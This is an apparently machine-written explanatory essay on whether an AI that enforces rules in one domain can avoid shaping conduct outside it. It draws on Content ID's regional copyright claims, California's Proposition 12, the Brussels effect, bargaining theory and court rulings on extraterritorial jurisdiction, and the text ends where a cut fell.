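# Can an AI that enforces rules in one domain avoid shaping behaviour outside it?

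## What it means for enforcement to reach beyond its domain

Automated enforcement uses software to detect breaches of a rule and impose consequences. Platforms use it to take down posts, and governments use it to fine drivers. Legal scholars have begun to ask what would happen if far more capable AI systems held similar powers. Most rules apply only to a particular place, group of people or type of act. Whether an automated enforcer can keep its effects within those limits depends on law, engineering and how people and firms outside the limits respond.

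Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007 to police copyright, is one of the largest automated enforcers. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and the software compares the sound of each upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks it, or leaves it online and collects its advertising revenue for the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder chose in advance. More than 90% of cases end with the last option. Copyright terms differ between countries. Dmitri Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use in the United States but stays under copyright in the European Union until 2045, so a video containing it should draw a claim on the composition in the European Union but not in the United States.

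In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested whether Content ID limits its claims to countries where a work is still under copyright. They uploaded recordings of 630 compositions by 22 composers, all still under copyright in the EU, as private videos, and noted which countries each resulting claim covered. When a composition was in the US public domain, 49% of the claims still applied in the United States, compared with 62% when it was not. Among works by the same composer, the gap shrank to between 6 and 10 percentage points. *Out of Tune?*, a conference abstract from the same project by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, states that Content ID "fails to account for regional variations in copyright protection".

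The cause was faulty data about where each right holds, not poor detection. When Content ID flagged a contemporary recording, it named the right work 97.9% of the time. Rights holders enter the territories themselves, apparently for a composer or a whole catalogue at once, and YouTube does not require them to give an expiry date. Uploaders have to dispute wrong claims themselves, and in 2025 they disputed 0.51% of roughly 2.5 billion claims. As a result, a right that survives only in Europe can redirect the earnings of a video in America. The audit recorded only claims, so it does not show how many American uploaders went on to avoid the music.

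### Domain, spillover and displacement

An *enforcer* is a state, platform, AI system or anyone else that detects breaches of a rule and imposes consequences for them. Its *domain* is the territory, people, service or kinds of act over which it has authority. For example, an AI with authority only to stop people from building biological weapons would have that one kind of act as its domain, and everything else people do, anywhere, would lie outside it.

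*Spillover* occurs when enforcement inside the domain brings conduct outside it closer to the rule. *Displacement* occurs when forbidden conduct moves from inside the domain to outside it. *Containment* means keeping an enforcer's effects on outside conduct small.

California's Proposition 12, which voters adopted in 2018, shows how one rule can produce any of these. It forbids the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs whose pens are too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. Its domain is sales in California, but almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, lists the choices open to farmers and meat processors. They can give all their pigs the required space, which is spillover. They can keep the Californian supply separate,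 which contains the rule's effect. Or they can leave the Californian market and sell the same pork elsewhere, which moves the forbidden sales across the state line.

A firm's choice among these depends largely on cost. The producers alleged that compliance would raise farm-level costs by 9.2%, and that some processors would need substantial new investment to separate and trace the compliant meat. Online, firms usually keep markets apart by geoblocking, which means denying a service or item to users whose connection appears to come from a particular place. This costs far less than rebuilding a slaughterhouse, but users can get around it with a virtual private network.

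### Making rules, judging cases and compelling obedience

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers because different rules govern each. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority "to exercise its power to compel compliance with law". The American Society of International Law (ASIL), working from an earlier edition of the same summary, defines enforcement slightly more widely, to include inducing people to comply and punishing those who do not.

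A state's power to make laws can reach further than its power to enforce them. A legislature can pass an extraterritorial law, which governs conduct outside its territory, even though its police have no authority to act there. The state can still give that law force by acting only within its own borders. According to an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society on cross-border speech rules, a country seeking a worldwide takedown can threaten to arrest a platform's local staff, seize its assets or order internet providers to cut it off.

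Automated systems tend to combine the three powers. In Content ID, the rights holder's stored instructions are the rule, a match is the verdict, and the system diverts the revenue immediately. A person reviews the case only if someone disputes it. An effect outside the domain can therefore start at any stage. The instructions may be too broad, the software may mistake a case outside the domain for one inside it, or the penalty may be impossible to confine to the domain. The American claims on Shostakovich come from faulty instructions, so a better matching algorithm would not remove them.

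### The AI enforcers that exist, and a stronger one

Automation has gone furthest in content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires platforms to report their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* records 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over 180 days. Of these, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million a day. The most commonly reported category is a breach of the platform's own terms and conditions, so much of this enforcement applies private rules whose scope the company sets.

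Age checks are spreading quickly and are now a legal duty across the UK, the EU, Australia and some US states, according to *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026). Methods range from document checks to self-declaration. The one that relies most on AI is facial age estimation, which predicts a person's age from an image of their face without trying to identify them. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by NIST, the US standards institute. With errors of that size, a safety margin wide enough to catch most teenagers will also stop some adults, so enforcement reaches people outside the rule's domain, which is defined here by age rather than territory.

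Traffic cameras are an older, simpler form of automated enforcement. A camera records a speeding car, and the owner gets a fine. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) suggests that AI agents could, with authorisation, watch ordinary street cameras for violations and issue the citations themselves. He thinks governments may eventually let such agents decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Agents with that discretion would partly set their own domain.

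A far more powerful system would differ first in how much it could detect. Human agencies have limited attention and catch only some offences. Kolt argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could make possible "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor infraction is detected and punished. It is hard to predict whether this would increase or reduce the effects outside the domain. Today, a firm that is unsure whether a rule covers it will probably escape notice. Under near-complete detection it might obey just in case, which would increase spillover. People determined to break the rule would have a stronger reason to leave the domain. But outsiders would have less to fear from an enforcer that never mistook acts outside the domain for acts inside it, provided they trusted its accuracy.

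An AI enforcer could also act without courts or police. A platform can delete a post but cannot detain its author, and a driver who refuses to pay a fine can usually force the matter before a judge. Courts and police have limited jurisdictions, which constrain any enforcer that depends on them. An AI with its own means of compulsion would not have those constraints. Its speed would make this worse. Kolt warns that people who want to contest a law might face sanctions before they could get a challenge heard, and a foreign government that objected to an enforcer's reach could also be too late. No existing system comes close to combining these abilities. Evidence from platforms and the pork industry helps explain the incentives of firms that operate on both sides of a boundary, and a stronger enforcer would not remove those incentives. The same evidence is much less useful for predicting how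 people behave when detection is certain.

### Three claims inside one sentence

The statement that an enforcer "inevitably shapes behaviour outside its domain" can mean quite different things, and they need different evidence:

- Claim 1: some outside effect always occurs.
- Claim 2: the effect is large.
- Claim 3: no design or law can make it small.

Claim 1 is close to trivial. In the Proposition 12 case, the producers asked for a near-automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered, in the opinion on FindLaw, that "virtually all state laws create ripple effects beyond their borders". Income taxes lead some people to move, and environmental laws influence where companies build factories. The Court had made the same observation in 1824 about quarantine and inspection laws. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, in the *Texas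 Law Review*, calls some extraterritorial effect of state law "virtually inevitable" in an interconnected country. No justice accepted the producers' ban, including the four who dissented on other points. If any change counts, however slight, then every rule that matters at all has effects outside its domain, and the claim doesn't help identify which rules to worry about.

The justices did disagree about how heavily the law burdened interstate commerce. Four of those who upheld it found that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The dissenters thought the burden was substantial because the law had implications for farms as far away as Indiana and North Carolina. Justice Brett Kavanaugh attributed this to California's market being so lucrative that almost any measure there would influence firms elsewhere. Gorsuch objected that a test based on market size would leave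 voters in small states with more power over what their own shops sell than voters in large states. This disagreement concerns both claim 2 and what should follow from it.

A natural way to judge whether an effect outside the domain is "large" is to compare it with the effect inside. By that measure Content ID does badly. It applied American claims to works out of copyright in the United States almost as often as to works still in copyright there, at least within one composer's catalogue. Yet claim 3 does not follow. The software can already vary its action by country, and Arnórsson and colleagues think YouTube could run at scale the methods they used to establish the copyright status of their sample. They used publication dates, the notices in a public archive of scores, and an AI model with web search. They argue that the errors persist because a platform that maximises its own payoff will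 typically spend too little on the quality of its rights data.

Containment can therefore be feasible and still not happen, because nobody with the power to bring it about has reason to pay for it. This thesis is weaker and easier to defend than claim 3, which a single working design in the relevant setting would refute. For people outside the domain, the result may be much the same under either thesis. The difference between the two theses matters again for a very powerful AI enforcer, because its builders might be able to determine through its design whether it is contained, before commercial incentives had any effect.

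### Effects that an enforcer intends and effects that it only causes

Some enforcers deliberately reach beyond their domain. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide. But many outside effects occur without any enforcer seeking them. According to the essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the Digital Services Act covers services offered in the EU and does not require platforms to change what Americans can see or post. Platforms nonetheless tend to write one set of content rules for the whole world, because a single system is simpler, cheaper and less likely to fail. If those rules move closer to European law, Americans will notice the change even though no European official asked for it. The influence of American law on speech abroad is older. Free speech advocates in other countries have long complained that platforms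 suppress locally lawful posts under American copyright law.

A rule's intent is not always clear. Proposition 12 regulates only what Californian shops may sell, but nearly all the barns it affects are in other states, and its supporters almost certainly knew that.

Intended and unintended effects outside the domain need different remedies. An enforcer that intends an outside effect will stop producing it once someone withdraws the order or corrects the aim. But an unintended effect comes about through other people's decisions, and it can persist even when the enforcer respects every limit on its authority. For example, an AI that neither acted nor wanted to act outside its domain could still change a great deal there if companies found it convenient to follow its rule everywhere.

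### Four views

The serious disagreement is over claims 2 and 3, where four positions recur. The first is that enforcement always shapes conduct outside its domain, often strongly. An example is the Brussels effect, Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to other countries through the pull of the EU market. Defenders of territorial limits think that courts, geoblocking and different rules for different users can keep the effect small. A third group proposes building the limit into the AI itself. Their "night-watchman AI" would be a superhuman system with authority only to keep the peace and to protect its ability to do so. The fourth position is that enforcement mostly moves forbidden conduct elsewhere, so behaviour outside the domain shifts away from the rule instead of towards it.

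## The view that enforcement always shapes conduct outside its domain

The best argument for this view is that people and firms whose conduct lies outside the domain adjust to an enforcer for their own reasons. They may want to sell to customers inside the domain, or be negotiating with someone who could call on the enforcer. They may expect the domain to grow, or be unsure where it ends. An enforcer that doesn't influence them in one of these ways can still influence them in another.

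### The pull of a large market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and more briefly in *Exporting Standards* (2014). A foreign firm that sells in the EU faces the same choice as the pork producers who supply California. It follows the EU rule everywhere if running a second, laxer version of its business for other markets would cost more than it saved. Bradford writes of "involuntary incentives" because firms would often prefer a different rule but would lose more by giving up their European customers than by complying.

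Five conditions have to hold, in her account, and the effect is weak or absent where one of them is missing:

| Condition | Why it matters | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Firms cannot replace the lost sales elsewhere | American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU and hardly responded to its rules on scrapped vehicles, unlike Japanese and Korean makers |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator needs expertise and the power to punish firms or exclude them | Some Asian economies grew faster than their regulatory institutions |
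| Strict rules | A firm that meets the strictest rule can usually sell under laxer ones too | EU members disagree about whether to have common corporate tax rules at all |
| Targets that cannot move | Firms cannot escape the rule by relocating | Financial trading could shift to other centres if the EU taxed it |
| Operations that are costly to divide | Firms save money by following one rule everywhere | Film distributors divide DVDs by region code |

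If only the last condition is missing, foreign firms comply only in Europe. Division can be difficult for several reasons. Many American manufacturers found separate product lines too expensive, and Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the products. With mergers the obstacle is legal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, it therefore stopped the merger everywhere, although American authorities had already cleared it. American farmers who grow genetically modified crops could in principle grow one crop for Europe and another for home, but they would have to stop pollen drifting between fields and use separate equipment and storage. Some grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

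Bradford also gave Google as an example because it had technical difficulty isolating its European data, though she expected that new technology might remove such obstacles. Treating users differently by region now seems fairly common online. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter found that most US services in his sample gave EU users more privacy protection than they gave US users.

A firm that cannot divide its operations may also face several strict regulators at once. If each is strictest on a different point, the firm may end up following a combination of rules that none of them required. The same could happen with several AI enforcers, even if each enforced a modest rule.

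The phrase "Brussels effect" covers several different things, and not all of them support the view. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four:

- Some EU laws apply expressly to firms abroad whose actions have effects in the EU.
- Legislatures elsewhere copy EU laws.
- Companies extend EU rules to their global operations without any legal duty to do so.
- The EU gets its standards into international agreements and technical standards.

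Only the companies' voluntary extension is clearly spillover. A law that expressly covers foreign firms has a wider domain to begin with, and a legislature that copies a law sets up a new enforcer with its own domain. Bradford argues that company adoption can lead to legislative adoption, because exporters that have already paid to meet EU standards often lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on domestic competitors. Greenleaf disagrees about privacy, arguing that European-style statutes spread because legislatures adopted them directly, not because companies had changed first. If he is right, much of the visible convergence reflects political choices that foreign governments were free not to make.

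A firm may voluntarily offer strict privacy terms everywhere, either because customers outside the jurisdiction that requires them will pay for them or because keeping separate terms for each market costs more. Frankenreiter separates these causes because only the second can leave both the firm and its foreign customers worse off than under the customers' local rule.

How far this applies to an AI enforcer depends on what it can withhold. An AI policing a large national market would have the same influence as the market's present regulators and could detect more breaches. An AI with authority only over building biological weapons would control no market, so firms would not need to please it to protect their sales. A laboratory supplier might still apply the same safeguards to all its customers if it could not easily tell which orders were dangerous, but that is a much smaller effect than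 the one Bradford describes.

### Bargains made in the enforcer's shadow

An enforcer can also influence private deals that never come before it. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) used the example of divorce, citing estimates that American couples probably contested fewer than 10% of divorces in court. The other couples reached their own agreements, which judges usually approved with little scrutiny. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce lasted four minutes.

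The law still influenced those agreements, because each spouse knew roughly what a court would order if the talks failed. Mnookin and Kornhauser call these expected outcomes "bargaining chips". Suppose the law always gives the mother custody, the father two weekends a month, and each a fixed share of the money. Neither will accept anything they like less than that. They may still agree on something different, for example if the father offers money for more time with the children. If the legislature changes what courts would order, the range of possible agreements changes too, including for couples who never see a judge.

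Besides the order they expect from a court, parents' settlements depend on what they want, how uncertain the court's decision is, what going to court would cost, and how each side bluffs or threatens. Uncertainty favours whichever spouse minds risk less. If each parent has an even chance of winning full custody, one who fears losing the child altogether may settle for less than half of the child's time.

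Divorcing couples are within the court's jurisdiction, so this shows only that an enforcer influences cases it does not decide. Stevenson and Wolfers's 2006 article with the same main title, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, comes closer to showing an effect outside the domain. It studied American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Thirty-six states and the District of Columbia had adopted such laws at different times, and 14 other states served as controls. Household surveys from 1976 and 1985 indicated that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% where the law had changed.

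The new divorce laws regulated how a marriage could end, not how spouses treated each other during it. Some of the decline in domestic violence must have come from violent marriages ending, but that cannot account for all of it, because the reforms reduced the married share of the population by only about 1 to 2% over a decade, while more than 10% of couples reported some violence. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that violence also fell in marriages that continued, because an abused spouse could now credibly threaten to leave. They infer this from the size of the decline and did not observe any couple's negotiations.

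The same logic applies to an AI with authority only to prevent violence. Suppose two villages share a river, and the stronger one could previously threaten to seize the water. Once that threat is empty, the weaker village can hold out for a larger share. The AI has no authority over water and need not know that the villages made a deal. This is an effect outside the AI's domain, though not spillover in the strict sense, because there is no rule about water for the villages to move towards. Limiting the AI's authority further would not remove the effect, which occurs whenever the ban on violence works. Its size depends on how many bargains had depended on a threat of force.

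People can respond to a fallback only if they know about it and think they could use it. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats the extent of law's influence on negotiations as an open question. It hypothesises that this influence depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers take part and whether they draw on networks of people with relevant information. An AI enforcer that few people understood might influence private deals weakly at first, and more strongly as knowledge of it spread.

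### Complying before the rule arrives

Outsiders may also comply now because they expect the domain to include them later. Suppose a company building a factory could meet a foreign rule at an added cost of 30 now, or convert the factory later for 100. Leaving aside interest, the company expects to save money by complying now if it thinks the chance that the rule will reach it is above 30%. If it complies and the rule never reaches it, the enforcer will have changed the design of a factory it never had authority over.

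Companies outside the EU have some reason to expect that its rules will one day apply to them. Bradford notes that the EU's market has grown as new countries have joined, and that it has considerable leverage over countries that hope to become members. A manufacturer in one of these countries can foresee which rules it will probably face. Bradford does not measure how much early compliance this produces. It would be hard to measure, because a manufacturer that adopts EU standards before its country joins may just want to export to the EU now.

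People who expect an enforcer's domain to grow may comply early, but they may also hurry to do something before it is banned. Early compliance makes most sense for long-lived investments. Rushing makes most sense for acts that are over quickly, unless the enforcer might punish them retroactively.

An AI enforcer's domain could expand faster than a state's, and outsiders could have more fear of later punishment. To enforce rules in a new area, a state has to pass laws and hire staff, which gives outsiders time to adjust. The operator of an AI enforcer might extend its domain by changing its instructions. If the system had also kept detailed records of conduct outside its original domain, outsiders would have reason to fear punishment for acts that were permitted when they did them. This mechanism would be much weaker if nobody could easily extend the domain.

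### Doubt about where the domain ends

An outsider who is unsure whether a rule applies has to allow for the possibility that it does. Economists have studied a problem similar to this boundary uncertainty, in which people don't know how strict a rule is. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a person who chooses how far to take a harmful activity before knowing where a court will set the legal limit. One example is a railway deciding how much risk to accept that sparks from its trains will set fire to nearby fields.

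Let *x* be the level of the activity, *B(x)* its benefit to the railway, and *L(x)* the harm to others. *F(x)* is the probability that the court will set the limit below *x*, in which case the railway pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is

*B(x) − F(x)L(x)*

Reducing *x* helps the railway in two ways. It lowers the damages, but that matters only if the court finds the railway liable, so the chance of escaping liability encourages too little care. It also lowers the probability of liability itself, which encourages extra care. At the socially best level of activity, *x\**, the net incentive to do more is

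*[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)*

where the primes denote rates of change. If the expression is positive, the railway takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the railway is more careful than the law would ideally require. Uncertainty about a rule can therefore push conduct either way, a result that became well known through Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

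Many decisions near a boundary are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to ship a product, which leave no room for a little extra care. Calfee and Craswell treat these choices as a special case, with simpler arithmetic. The outsider compares the gain from the act with the expected penalty, which is the chance that the act falls inside the domain, times the chance of detection, times the penalty.

Suppose the gain is 50, the penalty is 1,000, and the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the act falls inside the enforced domain. If the AI detects 5% of violations, the expected penalty is 5, so the outsider goes ahead. If it detects 95%, the expected penalty rises to 95 and the outsider gives the act up. The table shows how the result varies with the outsider's doubt.

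| Chance that the act falls inside | Expected penalty with 5% detection | Expected penalty with 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 950 |
| 10% | 5 | 95 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

With 95% detection, the outsider gives up the act if the chance that it falls inside the domain is above about 5.3%. With 5% detection, even someone certain that the act is forbidden would do equally well by acting or refraining. The stronger enforcer therefore deters far more conduct outside its domain, even though the domain is the same. Risk-averse people would refrain at even lower probabilities.

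This result depends on keeping the penalty at 1,000. Economists of law have traditionally recommended higher penalties when offenders are less likely to be punished, a recommendation that Calfee and Craswell discuss and qualify. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that catches nearly everyone can use lower penalties. With 95% detection, a penalty of 60 would cost a clear offender 57 on average, enough to deter an act worth 50. The outsider with a 10% doubt would expect to lose only 5.7 and would go ahead.

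If outsiders think there is a 10% chance that their acts fall inside the enforcer's domain, they will give up acts worth up to a tenth of the largest gain that the enforcer can deter inside it. An enforcer can therefore keep its spillover small if it needs to deter only small gains, but not if it relies on punishment to deter people who have a great deal to gain from a forbidden weapon. An AI that simply blocked forbidden acts would worry outsiders less, because if an act turned out to be forbidden, they would lose only the gain and whatever they had put into preparation.

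### What an advance answer would need

An AI enforcer could reduce uncertainty about the limits of its domain by telling people, before they act, whether an act falls inside them. If the answer was no and the outsider believed it, the 10% doubt in the example would fall towards zero. At 1%, the expected penalty under 95% detection would be 9.5, well below the gain of 50.

Human authorities already offer such answers, but few people ask for them. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, examined the binding rulings that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives taxpayers on planned transactions. The IRS issued 1,436 of these rulings in 2007, while taxpayers filed 79,479 internal appeals against its decisions. The standard fee was $10,000 and most rulings took at least three months, but Givati thinks the risk of scrutiny deterred taxpayers more. The IRS audited only about 1% of returns,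 so most doubtful transactions would escape attention, while requesting a ruling guaranteed that an official would look at the transaction and alerted the IRS to its weakest point.

A stronger enforcer would largely remove this reason for silence. With 5% detection, the outsider in the example expects to make 45 by acting without asking, which is the gain of 50 minus an expected penalty of 5. Asking first is also worth 45, because the outsider has a 90% chance of clearance and must otherwise give up the act. Any fee or delay therefore makes it better not to ask. With 95% detection, acting without asking would lose 45 on average, so an outsider who does not ask will do nothing. Asking is then worth 45 more than doing nothing. An AI could also answer immediately and charge almost nothing.

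But outsiders would have to reveal their plans. An IRS ruling protects a taxpayer only if the transaction goes ahead substantially as described, and an AI's answer would presumably need a similar condition. A company with trade secrets or a foreign government might refuse to disclose enough. If outsiders did agree, they would routinely submit their plans to an enforcer with no authority over them, which would itself be a large change in their behaviour.

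They would also have to believe that the answer bound everyone who could punish them. In January 2016 the United States and Europe lifted sanctions on Iran under an agreement limiting its nuclear programme. Reuters' *Kerry seeks to soothe European bank nerves over Iran trade* reported that the United States kept others, including a ban on processing Iran-linked dollar payments through its financial system. That May, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers to assure them they could resume business with Iran. RFE/RL's *Banks Still Wary Of Doing Business With Iran Despite U.S. Urging* reported that Standard Chartered, which had paid large fines for earlier breaches, said afterwards that its plans had not changed.

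Kerry did not control prosecutions by the Department of Justice, which had fined foreign banks about $15 billion since 2010 over alleged breaches of sanctions and other financial rules, including $8.9 billion from BNP Paribas. Banks wanted a guarantee from the department, and Kerry had not obtained one, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*. Banks had other worries about Iran, so the episode does not show how much distrust alone affected them. An AI that both answered questions and imposed penalties would avoid the split between departments, but only if no operator, court or later version of the system could disregard its answers.

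The answer must also last as long as the act it covers. GBH's *John Kerry's Awkward Push for Investment in Iran* (2016) explained that American sanctions could "snap back" if Iran broke the agreement, and in 2018 the United States restored them after leaving it. A one-day assurance may be enough for a single payment, but someone building a factory needs one that will hold for decades. That is difficult to provide if someone can change the AI's instructions.

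Finally, an enforcer sometimes has to decide how far its own authority extends. Better information can settle doubts about the facts of a case, but if the words defining the domain are unclear, there is no answer until the enforcer gives one. The enforcer may also lean towards a wide reading. Givati argues that the IRS is more reluctant in advance rulings than in audits to adopt a reading that would reduce future tax revenue, because rulings are public and other taxpayers can expect the same treatment. An AI built mainly to avoid missing forbidden acts could show a similar bias and tell outsiders in doubtful cases that the rule applies to them.

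Uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017). Baker and Raskolnikov, in the paper of the same title, add that large corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Some firms outside the enforcer's domain could therefore prefer a wider domain with a clear boundary to a narrower one with a vague boundary.

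Advance answers would in any case address only doubt about where the boundary lies. Dow Chemical already knew that its American sales fell outside EU law. Even if the AI clearly disclaimed authority over water, the village with the stronger bargaining position would keep that advantage, and people might still carry habits formed under a rule to places where it does not apply.

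## The view that territorial limits can hold

Lawyers who defend territorial limits are making a claim about what an enforcer can require, and they accept that a company such as Dow Chemical may follow a foreign rule at home because it finds that cheaper. Over the past century, courts have developed rules on how far a state's laws and orders reach, and these lawyers think enforcers mostly respect them. If they are right, most of the remaining spillover comes from firms' and individuals' own choices.

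### Acting abroad and making law about conduct abroad

In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try him for something he had done aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice.

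France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, and Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) sided with Turkey, but it distinguished sharply between acting abroad and making law about conduct abroad. Without permission, a state may not "exercise its power in any form" in another state's territory. Inside its own territory, it has wide discretion to apply its laws to events elsewhere. Turkey had arrested Demons in its own port. The judges wrote that if a warship at the scene had sent an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence, that would undoubtedly have broken international law. They added that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the law treats like Turkish territory, and that many countries' courts regard an offence as committed where its effects occur.

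The judgment therefore strictly limits where a state may use force, but only loosely limits whose conduct its laws may cover. A state can still influence what people do outside its territory. A French officer who expects to call at Turkish ports has a reason to follow Turkish rules at sea, even though no Turkish official can board his ship there. The strict limit fully protects only people who can keep themselves and their property out of the enforcer's territory.

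### Effects, conduct and a presumption of staying home

American competition law later made effects a basis for jurisdiction in their own right. *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), or *Alcoa*, concerned an agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad to restrict their output. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held that American law covered such an agreement if the producers intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did affect them. This rule, known as the effects doctrine, is a weak limit because trade connects most large economies. European lawyers have long complained about how aggressively the United States applied its competition law abroad, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

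American courts also apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, which limits a federal statute to conduct within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and set it out in two steps in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A court first asks whether Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" extended the provision to foreign conduct. If Congress did not, the court identifies the provision's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

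The second step can be hard to apply, as the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* showed. Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment. A former distributor and several related foreign companies sold their own products under Hetronic's trademarks, mostly outside the United States. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for the companies' conduct worldwide, and the trial judge banned them from using the marks anywhere. All nine justices agreed that the trademark statute does not apply abroad, and they threw out the appeals court's ruling that it covered all the foreign infringement.

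But the justices split five to four on what counts as a domestic case. The majority looked at where the defendant had used the mark in commerce. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and three others would have asked whether consumers in the United States were likely to be confused. She wrote that the majority's reading "significantly waters down protections for U.S. trademark owners", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Limits Foreign Reach of U.S. Trademark Law*. If a company sells a counterfeit in Vienna and the product later confuses a buyer in Ohio, the sale is outside the statute's domain under the majority's test but could be inside it under Sotomayor's, although both tests start from the same presumption.

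The presumption exists partly to avoid friction between countries. Courts also try to avoid it through comity, the restraint they show towards other states' laws. This restraint is partly self-interested, because when a country's judges order changes to what foreigners may read, they invite foreign judges to do the same to that country's citizens.

### Which foreign firms the GDPR covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 3 sets out three main ways in which a firm can come under it:

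- **Establishment.** The firm handles personal data in the context of the activities of an office or branch in the EU, wherever the handling itself takes place.
- **Targeting.** A firm with no EU establishment offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU and handles their data in doing so.
- **Monitoring.** Such a firm monitors how people behave, so far as they do so within the EU.

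The targeting test depends on whether the firm evidently intends to serve people in the EU. An Ohio bakery is not covered merely because its site opens in Paris, but if it lists prices in euros and offers delivery to France, it has to follow the GDPR for its French customers. It can still treat its Ohio customers as American law allows. The Digital Services Act uses similar evidence, including language, currency and local advertising.

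The targeting test reduces uncertainty about the boundary because it gives outsiders a fairly clear way to stay outside the law. The other two grounds for applying the law are harder to avoid. A firm that tracks its visitors for advertising may be monitoring Europeans without having sought any European customers. The law can also protect people who have never been to Europe if an EU office's activities involve their data.

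### Orders to remove material worldwide

A court that has authority over a firm still has to decide how far its order should reach. Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, calls this the "scope of jurisdiction". The question matters most online, where a platform can often delete something for the whole world as easily as for one country.

Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2016 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from every version of its search engine. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on the dispute in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019). The court found that EU law covered Google, whose French office sold the advertising that made the search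 engine profitable. It also accepted that worldwide removal would protect people most fully, and that the EU legislature could require it.

However, many other countries do not recognise the right, or balance privacy against access to information differently. The court declined to assume that the EU had chosen to extend the right beyond its own territory, because nothing in the legislation showed this. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries, and to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" searchers in the EU from reaching them some other way.

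The judges also wrote that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. CNIL promptly claimed that power for "certain cases", according to Business Recorder (2019). Zalnieriute (2020) notes that many saw the ruling as a win for Google even though it left this possibility open.

Nine days later the same court decided *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to take down a post that called her a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor", words that would be lawful in many countries. Austria's supreme court asked whether the EU's e-commerce directive prevented national courts from ordering removal worldwide. The CJEU held that it did not, provided the order stayed within international law, and left member states to work out what that law allowed. As far as the Stanford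 essay's author knew in 2025, the Austrian courts never made a worldwide order in the case.

The ruling also let courts extend an order to equivalent posts, as long as the platform did not have to assess for itself how they differed from the original. This condition suits automated enforcement. If a court made such an order worldwide, a filter could remove matching posts everywhere without anyone checking whether they were lawful where people read them.

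The Canadian order that Google had to follow worldwide arose from a dispute between Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, and its distributor Datalink. Equustek accused Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a competing device. Datalink broke several court orders and kept selling online, so a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results everywhere until the trial. In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. In a passage quoted by the law firm BLG, Justice Rosalie Abella wrote: "The Internet has no borders — its natural habitat is global." Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have done little.

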